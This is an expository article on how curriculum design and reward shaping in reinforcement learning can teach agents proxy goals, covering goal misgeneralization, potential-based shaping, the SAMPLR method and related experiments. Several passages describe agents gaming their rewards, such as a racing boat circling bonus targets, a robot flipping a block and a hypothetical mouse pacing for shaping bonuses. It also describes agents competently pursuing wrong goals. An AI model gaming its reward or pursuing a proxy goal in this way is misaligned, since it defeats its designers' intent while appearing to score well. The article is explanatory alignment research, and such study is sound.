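# How the choice of training situations in a curriculum can teach an agent a proxy goal

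## What curricula and reward shaping change in training

Curriculum learning trains a computer program by controlling which situations it practises on and when, usually with easy situations first and hard ones later. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward, the main alternative is reward shaping, in which the designer keeps the situations the same and adds extra rewards for signs of progress. A known risk is that the program may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. A curriculum leaves the reward unchanged, but it can still teach the wrong goal, because the choice of situations determines which features of the environment accompany the reward during practice. For example, if the reward is always in the same corner, a program can do perfectly well by learning to go to that corner.

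### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

The agent is the learning program. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment and chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a task by six components: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a set of states that end the episode.

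Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on automatic curricula, builds it from the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Take a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. The reward is 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, reaching the cheese at t = 20 gives a return of about 0.82, and reaching it at t = 100 gives about 0.37, so the discount factor by itself makes short routes better than long ones.

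A reward like this, which the agent receives in very few of its interactions, is called sparse, and one it receives in many is called dense. Sparse rewards make learning slow. In the maze, an untrained agent moves more or less at random. Suppose the route to the cheese passes ten junctions with two ways forward at each, and a single wrong turn leads to a dead end. An agent that guesses at every junction finds the cheese in one run out of 1,024 on average. Every other run ends with a return of 0, and while all the returns are 0, the learning algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one action over another.

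### Adding rewards or choosing situations

Reward shaping addresses the problem by giving the agent extra rewards along the way. The designer might add a small bonus for each step that brings the mouse closer to the cheese, so that even a failed run provides some information about which moves were good. The reward r becomes r + F, where F is the shaping term. An arbitrary F can change which policy is best. The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* identified a form of F, called potential-based shaping, that never does.

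A curriculum does not change the reward r. The trainer might start the mouse just before the last two junctions, where guessing succeeds in one run out of four, and move the starting point back as the agent improves. Or the trainer might begin with small mazes, or with cheese close to the start. Jiang, following game designers, uses "level" to mean one concrete setting of the environment, such as a maze with given walls, start and cheese position. The training distribution gives the probability of each level coming up during training. A curriculum is a training distribution that changes over time, either on a fixed schedule or in response to the agent's progress. If the levels are varied but their distribution stays the same throughout training, the method is called domain randomization.

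The difference fits in one expression. Let J(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ, and let Pₜ(θ) be the probability of drawing level θ at stage t of training. At that stage the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards a higher value of

Σ Pₜ(θ) · J(π, θ), summed over all levels θ.

Reward shaping changes J, while a curriculum changes P. What the agent learns depends on both, so a curriculum can change the training objective even when the reward stays the same.

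Whether moving the cheese changes the reward function depends on how the state is defined. If the state consists only of the mouse's coordinates, then "1 for reaching the top right corner" and "1 for reaching the centre" are different reward functions, so moving the cheese changes the reward. If the state also includes the cheese's position, the rule "1 for reaching the cheese" holds in every maze, and a curriculum leaves the reward unchanged in this sense. Narvekar and colleagues allow each task in a curriculum to have its own reward function, and their survey groups methods that move the goal with methods that alter the reward. Jiang uses a formalism in which all levels share one reward function and the features that vary, such as the positions of obstacles, enter through the transition function.

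Some methods called curricula also change the reward, which makes them mixtures of curriculum and shaping. Narvekar and colleagues count as a curriculum method 2018 work by Riedmiller and colleagues, in which a scheduler gives the agent auxiliary tasks with the same states and transitions as the main task but different rewards. They also include a 2018 method by Bansal and colleagues that starts with a dense reward for exploration and gradually fades it out. If an agent trained this way learns the wrong goal, the changed rewards could well be the cause, so we cannot learn much from such methods about the effect of the choice of levels alone.

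### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

The designer writes a reward to express an objective, the true goal. Specification gaming occurs when an agent scores highly on the reward but fails to do what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Shaping terms are one cause of specification gaming. For example, a racing boat went in circles to hit the same bonus targets repeatedly.

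The mouse could do something similar. Suppose each step towards the cheese earns a bonus of 0.1 and steps away carry no penalty. With γ = 0.99, walking 20 steps straight to the cheese, which ends the episode, returns about 2.6, while pacing back and forth forever returns about 5.0. If the learning algorithm finds the pacing policy, it has worked correctly, and the fault is in the reward.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. A proxy goal is a different objective from the intended one that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner" lead to the same moves throughout training. They lead to different moves only when the cheese is somewhere else.

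*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a useful test in a footnote for telling reward gaming from goal misgeneralization, which is to score the behaviour that looks wrong on the reward exactly as written. A gaming agent scores highly. The pacing mouse, for example, gets 5.0, while a mouse that doesn't game the reward gets 2.6. A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly, as when the mouse that runs to the corner gets nothing because the cheese is in the centre. The test can't reveal this misgeneralization on the training mazes, where the corner-seeking mouse earns as much as a cheese-seeking one.

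A poor score does not establish goal misgeneralization either, because an agent that has broken down also scores poorly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. During training, a second bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though its own past rewards were among its observations. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following made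 its score worse.

Langosco and colleagues give the notion of competence a formal definition. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the new environment. Either the path comes from an agent that is optimizing some reward function R, or it comes from a "device", a policy d with no objective behind it. Each explanation has a probability, averaged over the candidates with prior weights η:

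p(τ | agent) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

p(τ | device) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over devices d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths, the agent explanation is more probable than the alternative. The calculation worked as intended in a small gridworld, where it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. In much larger environments the sums become intractable, and there is no obvious way to choose the priors. In their video-game experiments, Langosco and colleagues therefore hypothesize a proxy goal that fits the observed behaviour and concede that other objectives might also fit.

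Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. Their definition does not require the system to contain an internal representation of a goal, so saying that an agent "pursues" the corner describes what it does across many situations, without implying anything about what happens inside the network.

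*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the failures can also occur together, when the designer writes an imperfect reward and the agent then generalizes badly from it. A poor score on the written reward therefore does not prove that the reward was sound.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, a set of mazes with the cheese always in one corner is itself a misspecification. This usage has some merit, since the designer did choose the mazes. But when an agent goes wrong, the designer most needs to know whether to change the reward or the training environment, and the broad usage blurs that distinction. Using "specification" to mean only the reward keeps the two problems separate.

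### Where the terms came from

Confusingly, animal trainers have long used the word shaping for something closer to a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that leads up to the one they want. In machine learning the idea of starting small goes back at least to Elman, who in 1993 taught a neural network a simple grammar and concluded that it succeeded because its capacity was limited at first and grew as it learned. Rohde and Plaut disputed this in 1999. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the strategy its name and a formal definition. If P(z) is the probability of example z in the target distribution, then at stage λ of the curriculum, with λ running from 0 to 1, the learner draws examples with probability

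Q(z; λ) ∝ W(z; λ) · P(z)

The weights W initially favour easy examples. They may only rise, the diversity of the examples must increase along with them, and at λ = 1 every weight is 1, so training ends on the target distribution. In one experiment, a network learned to classify rectangles, ellipses and triangles after training on easier shapes: squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on the easy shapes. Training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results.

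Narvekar and colleagues describe an early example from reinforcement learning. In 1996, Asada and colleagues trained a robot to shoot a ball into a goal by starting it close to the goal and then progressively farther away, using the goal's apparent size in the camera image to measure distance. People designed most such sequences by hand. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues automated the choice of starting points with an algorithm that takes random walks outward from a known goal state and keeps the starting points from which the agent's estimated return is neither too low nor too high. This is an adaptive curriculum, in which a rule or a second learner, the teacher, picks levels based on the agent's measured performance.

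In unsupervised environment design (UED), the teacher generates or selects levels from a space of possible levels. It often favours levels with the highest estimated regret, which is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent obtains there. Bengio and colleagues required a curriculum to end on a target distribution, but adaptive methods need not do so. Jiang warns that these methods typically shift the training data away from the deployment distribution, which is how likely each level is to occur where the trained agent is used.

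The term "goal misgeneralization" is newer than the concern behind it. Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of related problems to 2016. Much of that discussion was about learned models that themselves search for good actions, which goal misgeneralization does not require. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between what designers optimized a model for and what it appears to optimize. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues, and separately Mikulik, distinguished failures of capability from failures of goal, and in 2020 Hubinger called the latter "objective robustness failure." An early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper used that name too, but they later adopted Rohin Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization," partly to avoid confusion with faulty rewards.

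In a well-known experiment, agents learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, they mostly ran past it. The experiment used a correct reward and a fixed training distribution, with no curriculum. It shows that a training distribution can lead an agent to the wrong goal without any error in the reward. A curriculum is a training distribution that a person or algorithm keeps changing, so it may also change what the agent pursues, even if the reward stays the same.

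## When changing the training situations leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping and curricula both replace the original training problem with an easier one, so we need to know when the best policy for the easier problem is also best for the original. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem answers this for shaping. A short argument gives a similar guarantee for curricula, but its conditions are harder to meet in practice.

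### Potential-based shaping

A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, such as a higher number to squares nearer the cheese. Shaping is potential-based if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

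The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that follows it, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) are left. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) finish the proof in *Calculus on MDPs* by noting that if the process runs forever and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This term depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best whatever the transition probabilities are.

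Under a flat bonus of 0.1 per step, the mouse did best by pacing. Suppose we instead set Φ to −0.1 times the number of steps left to the cheese, and the mouse starts 20 steps away. A step forward now earns about 0.12, and the step back loses 0.08. Pacing forever earns exactly 2.0 in total, and so does sitting still. Walking to the cheese earns the same 2.0 from shaping plus about 0.82 for the cheese itself, so it is now better than either.

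Each round trip in this example still gives a small positive shaping reward. But the discounted total is the same for every policy, so no policy can gain an advantage by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that the theorem shows a cycle gives no shaping reward.

When episodes end, γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes and depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change the best policy. Suppose Φ is 30 minus the straight-line distance to the cheese, which is 20 steps away by the only path. Five steps from the start, a trapdoor ends the episode with no reward. It is one square from the cheese, on the other side of a wall. The final term at the trapdoor is γ⁵ × 29, or about 27.6. Reaching the cheese gives a final term of γ²⁰ × 30 plus a discounted reward of 0.82,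 or about 25.4 in total, so the best policy is now to jump through the trapdoor.

The standard remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains a drawback of this remedy. If the only reward is at the goal, every run that ends without reaching it now has the same return, so the agent cannot use returns to distinguish a failed run that ended near the goal from one that ended far away.

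Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: no other shaping term of this additive kind is safe for every possible transition function. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, even if the designer knows certain transitions are impossible, potential-based shaping remains the only safe form as long as the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches. Other shaping terms can still be harmless in a particular environment. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also change during training, if each transition uses the potential in force when the agent leaves s for Φ(s) and the one in force when it arrives at s′ for Φ(s′).

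All of this concerns which policy is best, but an agent may still fail to find that policy. Bahrpeyma describes experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping work better with deep networks, although the constant makes no difference in the idealized theory. He also classifies methods that change the mix of tasks separately from shaping. These methods don't change the reward, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged. Showing this for a curriculum requires a separate argument.

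### The corresponding argument for curricula

Suppose the agent can observe which level it is in, and training gives every level θ a probability P(θ) greater than zero. Let J(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ, as before, and let J*(θ) be the highest expected return that any policy achieves there. Then for every policy π

Σ P(θ) · J(π, θ) ≤ Σ P(θ) · J*(θ)

because no single term on the left can exceed its counterpart on the right. An agent that observes the level can follow the best policy for each level separately, which makes the two sides equal. A policy that falls short by δ on some level loses P(θ) · δ, which is more than zero. The policies that maximize the training objective are therefore exactly the ones that are optimal on every level. The probabilities do not appear in that description, so the trainer can weight the levels in any way without changing the best policy.

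If we count the level as part of the state, drawing a level is the same as drawing a starting state, and the argument becomes a special case of an older theorem. Bellman and Dreyfus showed in 1959 that some policy is optimal from every starting state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, use this theorem to study agents that train from one distribution of starting states and must perform well on another.

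The agent meets the condition if its observations contain every fact that affects which action is best, even if they don't include a label that identifies the level. For example, a mouse that sees the walls and the cheese meets the condition.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for shaping. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, whereas a curriculum preserves only the top of the ranking. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.82 when the cheese is there and nothing when the cheese is in the centre. A slow mouse that finds the cheese everywhere, but takes 100 steps, earns 0.37 in both cases. If 99% of the training mazes have the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeker averages 0.81 and beats the slow mouse. If only 10% do, it averages 0.08 and loses. A fast cheese-seeker beats both under either mix, but a learning algorithm works mostly with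 imperfect policies during training, and their ranking depends on the mix.

### Levels that never occur

If a level has probability zero, its term drops out of the sum. Every policy that is optimal on the remaining levels then gets the highest possible score, whatever it does on the missing one. For example, if the cheese is always in the corner during training, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse get the same score. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) exclude this case by assuming that every level that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. They note that without this assumption, the trained policy can be suboptimal on the missing levels.

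A curriculum changes its probabilities over time, so the argument applies to each stage separately. A curriculum that begins with corner mazes and later adds centre mazes meets the condition only once it has added them. One that drops a type of level after the agent has mastered it stops meeting the condition, because its last stage no longer rewards the agent for behaving well on those levels.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

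A very small probability is enough for the argument in theory, but it barely changes the training objective. If the cheese is in the centre of one maze in 10,000, the corner-seeking mouse falls short of the best average return by only 0.00008. Few training runs get that close to the optimum, so training could end with the agent still seeking the corner.

Research on policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that most increases its return, gives a more exact account. Consider a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for each action in each state. Agarwal and colleagues show that the effect of changing one of these probabilities on the return is proportional to

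d(s) · Q(s, a)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s during training, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. A state that the agent hardly ever visits therefore has hardly any influence on the update, however bad the agent's mistakes there are.

This becomes a bound on performance through a lemma that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. By their lemma, the gap between the optimal policy and the current one depends on how much better the optimal policy's actions are than the current policy's, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. Training measures possible improvements too, but it averages them over the states that the current policy visits. Moving from one average to the other costs at most the largest ratio between the two sets of visits, so

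shortfall in deployment ≤ C · G

Here G is the largest improvement in the training objective that the gradient still indicates. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time the optimal policy spends in a state in deployment to the share the current policy spends there in training.

If training reaches G = 0 and C is finite, the shortfall is zero for any deployment distribution, which agrees with the invariance argument. If training stops a little earlier, C multiplies the remaining G. If half the deployment mazes but only 1% of the training mazes have the cheese in the centre, that difference alone contributes a factor of 50 to the ratios in those mazes. If no training maze has the cheese in the centre, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) likewise describes mismatch measures in general as finite only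 if the training distribution covers every state with nonzero probability under the target distribution.

C can also be very large when the training and deployment levels are the same. In the maze with ten junctions, a mouse that guesses reaches the cheese once in 1,024 runs, while an optimal mouse reaches it every time. The states near the cheese then have a ratio of roughly a thousand or more, so the gradient can be close to zero even though the policy is terrible. Starting some runs near the cheese lowers C. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues point out that it can help to train on a different distribution from the one that matters. C therefore explains why it helps for a curriculum to widen the agent's experience and why narrowing it is risky.

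How much coverage matters depends on the algorithm. A lower bound shows that ordinary gradient methods cannot avoid depending on it, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, avoids this dependence when the policy is a table and the gradients are exact. It comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the starting distribution.

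With a limited network, the choice of training situations matters again. Their bound for the natural policy gradient then includes a mismatch coefficient multiplied by the approximation error, which is the smallest error that the available policies can achieve on the training distribution. Further training does not reduce this term. For example, a network that cannot work out the position of the cheese from the image has to send the mouse to the same place in every maze. The best place is wherever the cheese is most often, so the best policy available to the network depends on the mix of levels.

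### Facts the agent cannot observe

When the agent cannot observe a relevant fact, changing the training situations can change the best policy, even with perfect training and an unlimited network. The agent has to choose an action that works well on average across the possibilities, and the training distribution determines how much weight each possibility gets. Jiang and colleagues call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

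Their example is a self-driving car that has to cope with ice. Ice is rare, but a curriculum would sensibly include many icy roads because the car needs practice on them. The car cannot see whether the road ahead is icy, so the best policy for the curriculum may be to drive slowly everywhere. That policy performs poorly on real roads, most of which are dry.

To find when the shift matters, let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The value of a policy from that point on is an average over the levels that h leaves possible:

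V(π | h) = Σ P(θ | h) · V(π | h, θ), where P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) · p(h | θ)

The curriculum affects this only through P(θ), which works as a prior probability. If the history identifies the level, P(θ | h) is 1 for that level and 0 for all others, so the prior has no effect. The shift can change the best policy only through facts that remain uncertain given the history, which Jiang and colleagues call aleatoric parameters. These facts may be uncertain because the environment is random, or because finding them out would not be worthwhile. Even then, the shift does no harm if the same action is best under both distributions.

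An obvious remedy is to stop the curriculum from choosing the hidden facts. For example, the curriculum chooses the shape of the road, and the trainer samples ice at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It restores the right averages, but the car gets very little practice on ice.

### How SAMPLR corrects the shift

SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, is their method for keeping the extra practice without the wrong averages. It builds on prioritized level replay, an adaptive curriculum that trains on stored levels with high estimated regret, and it replaces the transitions the agent learns from. At each step on a replayed level:

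1. The agent has reached some history h, perhaps on a road with an unusual amount of ice.
2. The method computes how probable each setting of the hidden facts is given h, using the real frequencies as the prior, and draws a setting from that distribution.
3. A simulator carries out the agent's action under the drawn setting and returns a reward and a next state.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy with this fictitious transition in place of the real one.

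The curriculum still determines which situations the agent gets into, but the real frequencies determine what the agent learns to expect next. In the driving experiment, each track has its own ice rate q, which has a Beta(1, 15) prior with a mean of about 6%. If the car has driven over 20 tiles and 5 of them had ice, the updated distribution is Beta(6, 30), with a mean of about 17%. The method then uses this distribution to redraw the ice on the unvisited tiles.

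The proof that this works applies the same invariance argument to histories instead of levels. The agent observes its own history, so it can choose the best action after each one separately, and the best policy no longer depends on how often the curriculum produces each history. For a curriculum that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret, Jiang and colleagues prove the stronger result that on every level, including rare ones, the policy comes within ε of the best decisions for the histories that arise there. The theorem assumes that training has already come within ε of the optimum on the curriculum's own levels, so stopping training early can still be a problem.

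The method also needs a simulator that the trainer can reset to a chosen state, and knowledge of the real frequencies. If the estimate of those frequencies is biased, the policy will be biased too.

### The two experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on a game called Stochastic Fruit Choice. The agent goes through up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent cannot tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit. The apple is correct on 70% of levels, so always eating the apple gives an average reward of 2.1 and always eating the banana gives 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice if it is correct on more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%), so a fairly small shift in the training levels is enough to change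 which policy is best.

Each type of agent had ten training runs of 200 million steps. Domain randomization, which drew all levels at their real frequencies, levelled off at a return of about 1.0. Level replay did worst. Its curriculum swung between levels where the apple was correct and levels where the banana was, so the agent never settled on either. Level replay with naive grounding kept the apple correct in 70% of levels while increasing the number of rooms, and its agents solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this game because the hidden fact has no effect until the final reward.

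Agents trained with domain randomization saw the right frequencies and still did not choose the banana consistently, so frequencies were not the only difficulty. Comparing level replay with and without grounding is more informative, because the two methods differ only in what controls the hidden fact. The damage was smaller when the real frequency of the apple was 50% or 30%, which is further from the point where the best choice changes.

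In the second experiment, agents drove a simulated racing car on tracks with invisible patches of black ice. The car could neither accelerate nor brake on the ice. Training lasted 5 million steps, again with ten runs per method. The researchers tested the agents on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks, with ice at its real frequency and at much higher rates. The table gives the mean returns and standard errors.

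| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

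At the real frequency, each form of grounding tested raised the return of level replay from 543 to about 617. Without grounding, level replay scored 38 points below domain randomization, but the standard error of that difference is about 31, so the experiment does not clearly show that the uncorrected curriculum was worse than none. SAMPLR's own advantage appears on icy tracks, where it was statistically significant at ice rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. Fewer than one track in 2,000 has an ice rate above 40% under the real distribution, so an agent trained on that distribution gets almost no practice at such rates.

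The agent saw less ice under the uncorrected curriculum than under domain randomization, and it did not become the overcautious driver of the original example. The researchers explain that cars earn higher returns on dry tracks and that estimated regret grows with the size of the returns, so the curriculum favoured dry tracks. We therefore cannot assume that an adaptive curriculum will overrepresent the hard cases, and we have to measure the direction of the shift.

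The experiment also favoured SAMPLR by giving it a perfect model of the environment, through a second simulator, and the exact probabilities of ice. The gains might well be smaller with a learned model. SAMPLR took 42 hours to train, compared with 24 for the other methods.

### A wrong belief and a wrong goal

The overcautious driver overestimates how common ice is. Its policy would be best if real roads were as icy as the training roads, and its goal is still to get round the track quickly and safely. If the car had a sensor for ice and trained with it, the problem would disappear.

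The corner-seeking mouse has a different problem, because it can see the cheese. Jiang and colleagues say that the shift they study does not occur when a curriculum varies goals that the agent observes. SAMPLR would not help the mouse either. What the mouse has seen fully determines where the cheese is, so the fictitious transitions would be the same as the real ones.

Both agents act competently but get poor returns, so we cannot use returns to tell the two failures apart. The distinction is also less clear when a type of level never occurred in training. We could describe the mouse as believing that only the corner gives reward, and nothing in its training would contradict that belief.

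Changing the maze would help to distinguish them. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese only from nearby, and in training the cheese was in the corner 90% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will sensibly check the corner first. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, this habit wastes time, but the mouse will stop if it finds the cheese on the way and keep searching if the corner is empty. A mouse that pursues the corner will run past the cheese to get there.

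## How curriculum choices make other features predict the goal

A curriculum makes practice easier by holding something constant, such as by keeping the goal close or the maze small. The agent can then earn the reward by pursuing whatever the trainer held constant, and nothing in the early levels corrects it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing level" for a level that could correct the agent, because even optimal pursuit of the proxy goal can score worse there than optimal pursuit of the true goal. For the corner-seeking mouse, a maze is distinguishing if the cheese is in the centre but not if it is in the corner.

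The table lists six common ways to make early levels easier and a proxy goal each could teach. The last column gives the kind of training used to produce the evidence, because many of the experiments used fixed training distributions rather than curricula.

| What the trainer does | What comes to predict the reward | Proxy goal that fits | Training behind the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the agent near the goal | Conditions common to the nearby states | Go to the door, with or without the key | Working curriculum, but no test of this proxy |
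| Puts the goal in a fixed or easy place | Location or direction | Go to the corner | Fixed distributions |
| Begins with small or uncluttered levels | Being the nearest or only object | Go to the nearest object | Fixed distribution; training in stages with different goals |
| Makes useful objects plentiful | The number of objects collected | Collect keys | Fixed distribution |
| Adds a reliable helper | The helper's route | Follow the helper | Adaptive curriculum |
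| Uses short episodes | Whatever is useful early on | Collect shields | Fixed distributions |

### Starting near the goal

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) developed a curriculum for tasks such as placing a ring on a peg or turning a key in a lock with a simulated robot arm. The arm earns a reward only when it completes the task. When it trained from starting positions spread over the whole area around the goal, it learned to succeed only from positions very close to the goal, such as with the ring already on the peg. Its success rate was about 10% with the ring and 2% with the key.

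Reverse curriculum generation works outward from the goal:

1. The trainer supplies one state in which the task is complete.
2. A simulator takes runs of 50 random actions from that state, and the method draws 200 new starting states from the states along the way.
3. The agent trains from these 200 states and from 100 starting states of earlier rounds, which reduce forgetting.
4. The method keeps the starting states from which the agent succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and the next random runs begin there.

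The agent succeeds often enough in early runs to learn from them, and in later runs it only has to get to a state from which it has already learned to reach the goal. With this curriculum, the arm learned to complete both tasks from many distant starting positions.

The early starting states can share features other than being close to the goal. Suppose a robot has to fetch a key and then open a door, and it cannot put the key down. Random actions from the finished state lead only to states in which the robot has the key. Going to the door therefore earns the full reward from every starting state in the curriculum, and a robot that learns only to do that will walk up to a locked door when it starts without the key. Florensa and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant starting state and back. If the robot can drop the key, the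 curriculum will eventually include starts without it, but the early stages will contain few of them.

In one maze, the curriculum removed a misleading pattern. The agent was a point that had to reach a fixed goal at the end of a G-shaped corridor. When runs started all over the maze, very few reached the goal at first, and those few were likely to have come from the same side. The learning algorithm then pushed the agent to move in that one direction from everywhere, and some trained agents could reach the goal only from one side. When runs start all around the goal, as they did in the curriculum, early successes come from several directions, which makes this failure less likely.

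That benefit depends on the starting states spreading evenly. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that the starting states generated in a round may be biased and that the policy can then overfit to them. To counter this, they train several agents at once and periodically exchange the agents' critics, the networks that estimate expected return.

Florensa and colleagues kept the goal in the same place for each task, in both training and testing. Their results therefore show that the agents could reach the goal from many starting points, but not whether they would still have gone to it if it had been moved.

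### Fixed goals and simple levels

If the goal is always in the same easy place, the agent doesn't need to search for it, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. But location then predicts the reward perfectly, as with the cheese in the corner and the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained separate agents with regions of different sizes. The agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A curriculum that gradually moved the cheese outward would go through a similar series of regions. But each of these agents trained with only one region size, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradual widening would work better or worse.

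Small levels help an agent learn because it soon reaches the goal by wandering. Uncluttered levels help because it doesn't have to learn which objects to ignore. But when the goal is the only object in the maze, going to the nearest object earns the same reward as going to the goal. The reward also doesn't determine which property of the goal matters. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow line. When they instead offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem.

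*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a curriculum because its agents trained in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. An agent might first learn to reach a diamond in mazes with no other object, and then learn to reach a cross in mazes that also contain a plus sign as a distractor. The study covers 190 such training sequences and examines which objects the resulting 298 agents prefer. But the second stage often rewards a different object from the first, so these sequences can change the goal as well as the number of distractors. A curriculum in the strict sense would keep the goal the same and only add distractors.

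### Plentiful objects

Many tasks require the agent to collect something before it can earn a reward. If a robot must bring keys to locked chests, it will rarely pick up a key and then reach a chest by exploring at random. The trainer can make success more common by filling the early levels with keys or with chests.

In the game Keys and Chests, where an agent needs keys to open chests for a reward, training with scarce keys favours a different proxy goal from training with plentiful keys. If there are many chests and few keys, every key soon leads to a reward, so the agent can do well by valuing keys in themselves. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained this way went on collecting keys they didn't need. If keys are everywhere, an agent that heads straight for the chests will usually pick up enough keys by accident. It could learn to ignore keys, and would then fail on levels where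 it had to look for one. The experiment with scarce keys used a fixed distribution of levels rather than a curriculum, and the case with plentiful keys is an inference from the rules of the game.

### A helper that is always right

Shah and colleagues illustrated goal misgeneralization with an agent that followed a bot from sphere to sphere. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) had trained this agent for a project on learning by watching others, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*. The training worlds were simulated squares 16 to 37 metres wide, with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. The agent received a reward of 1 for the first sphere it entered and 1 for each later sphere it entered in the correct order, and it lost 1 for entering a wrong sphere.

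The correct order is a random cycle, which the agent may follow in either direction. With n spheres, a guessed order is right with probability

2 / (n − 1)!

which is one in 3 for four spheres, one in 12 for five and one in 60 for six. Finding the order by trial and error is therefore costly. The helper is a bot that has access to the correct order, so the agent can avoid most of the cost by watching where it goes.

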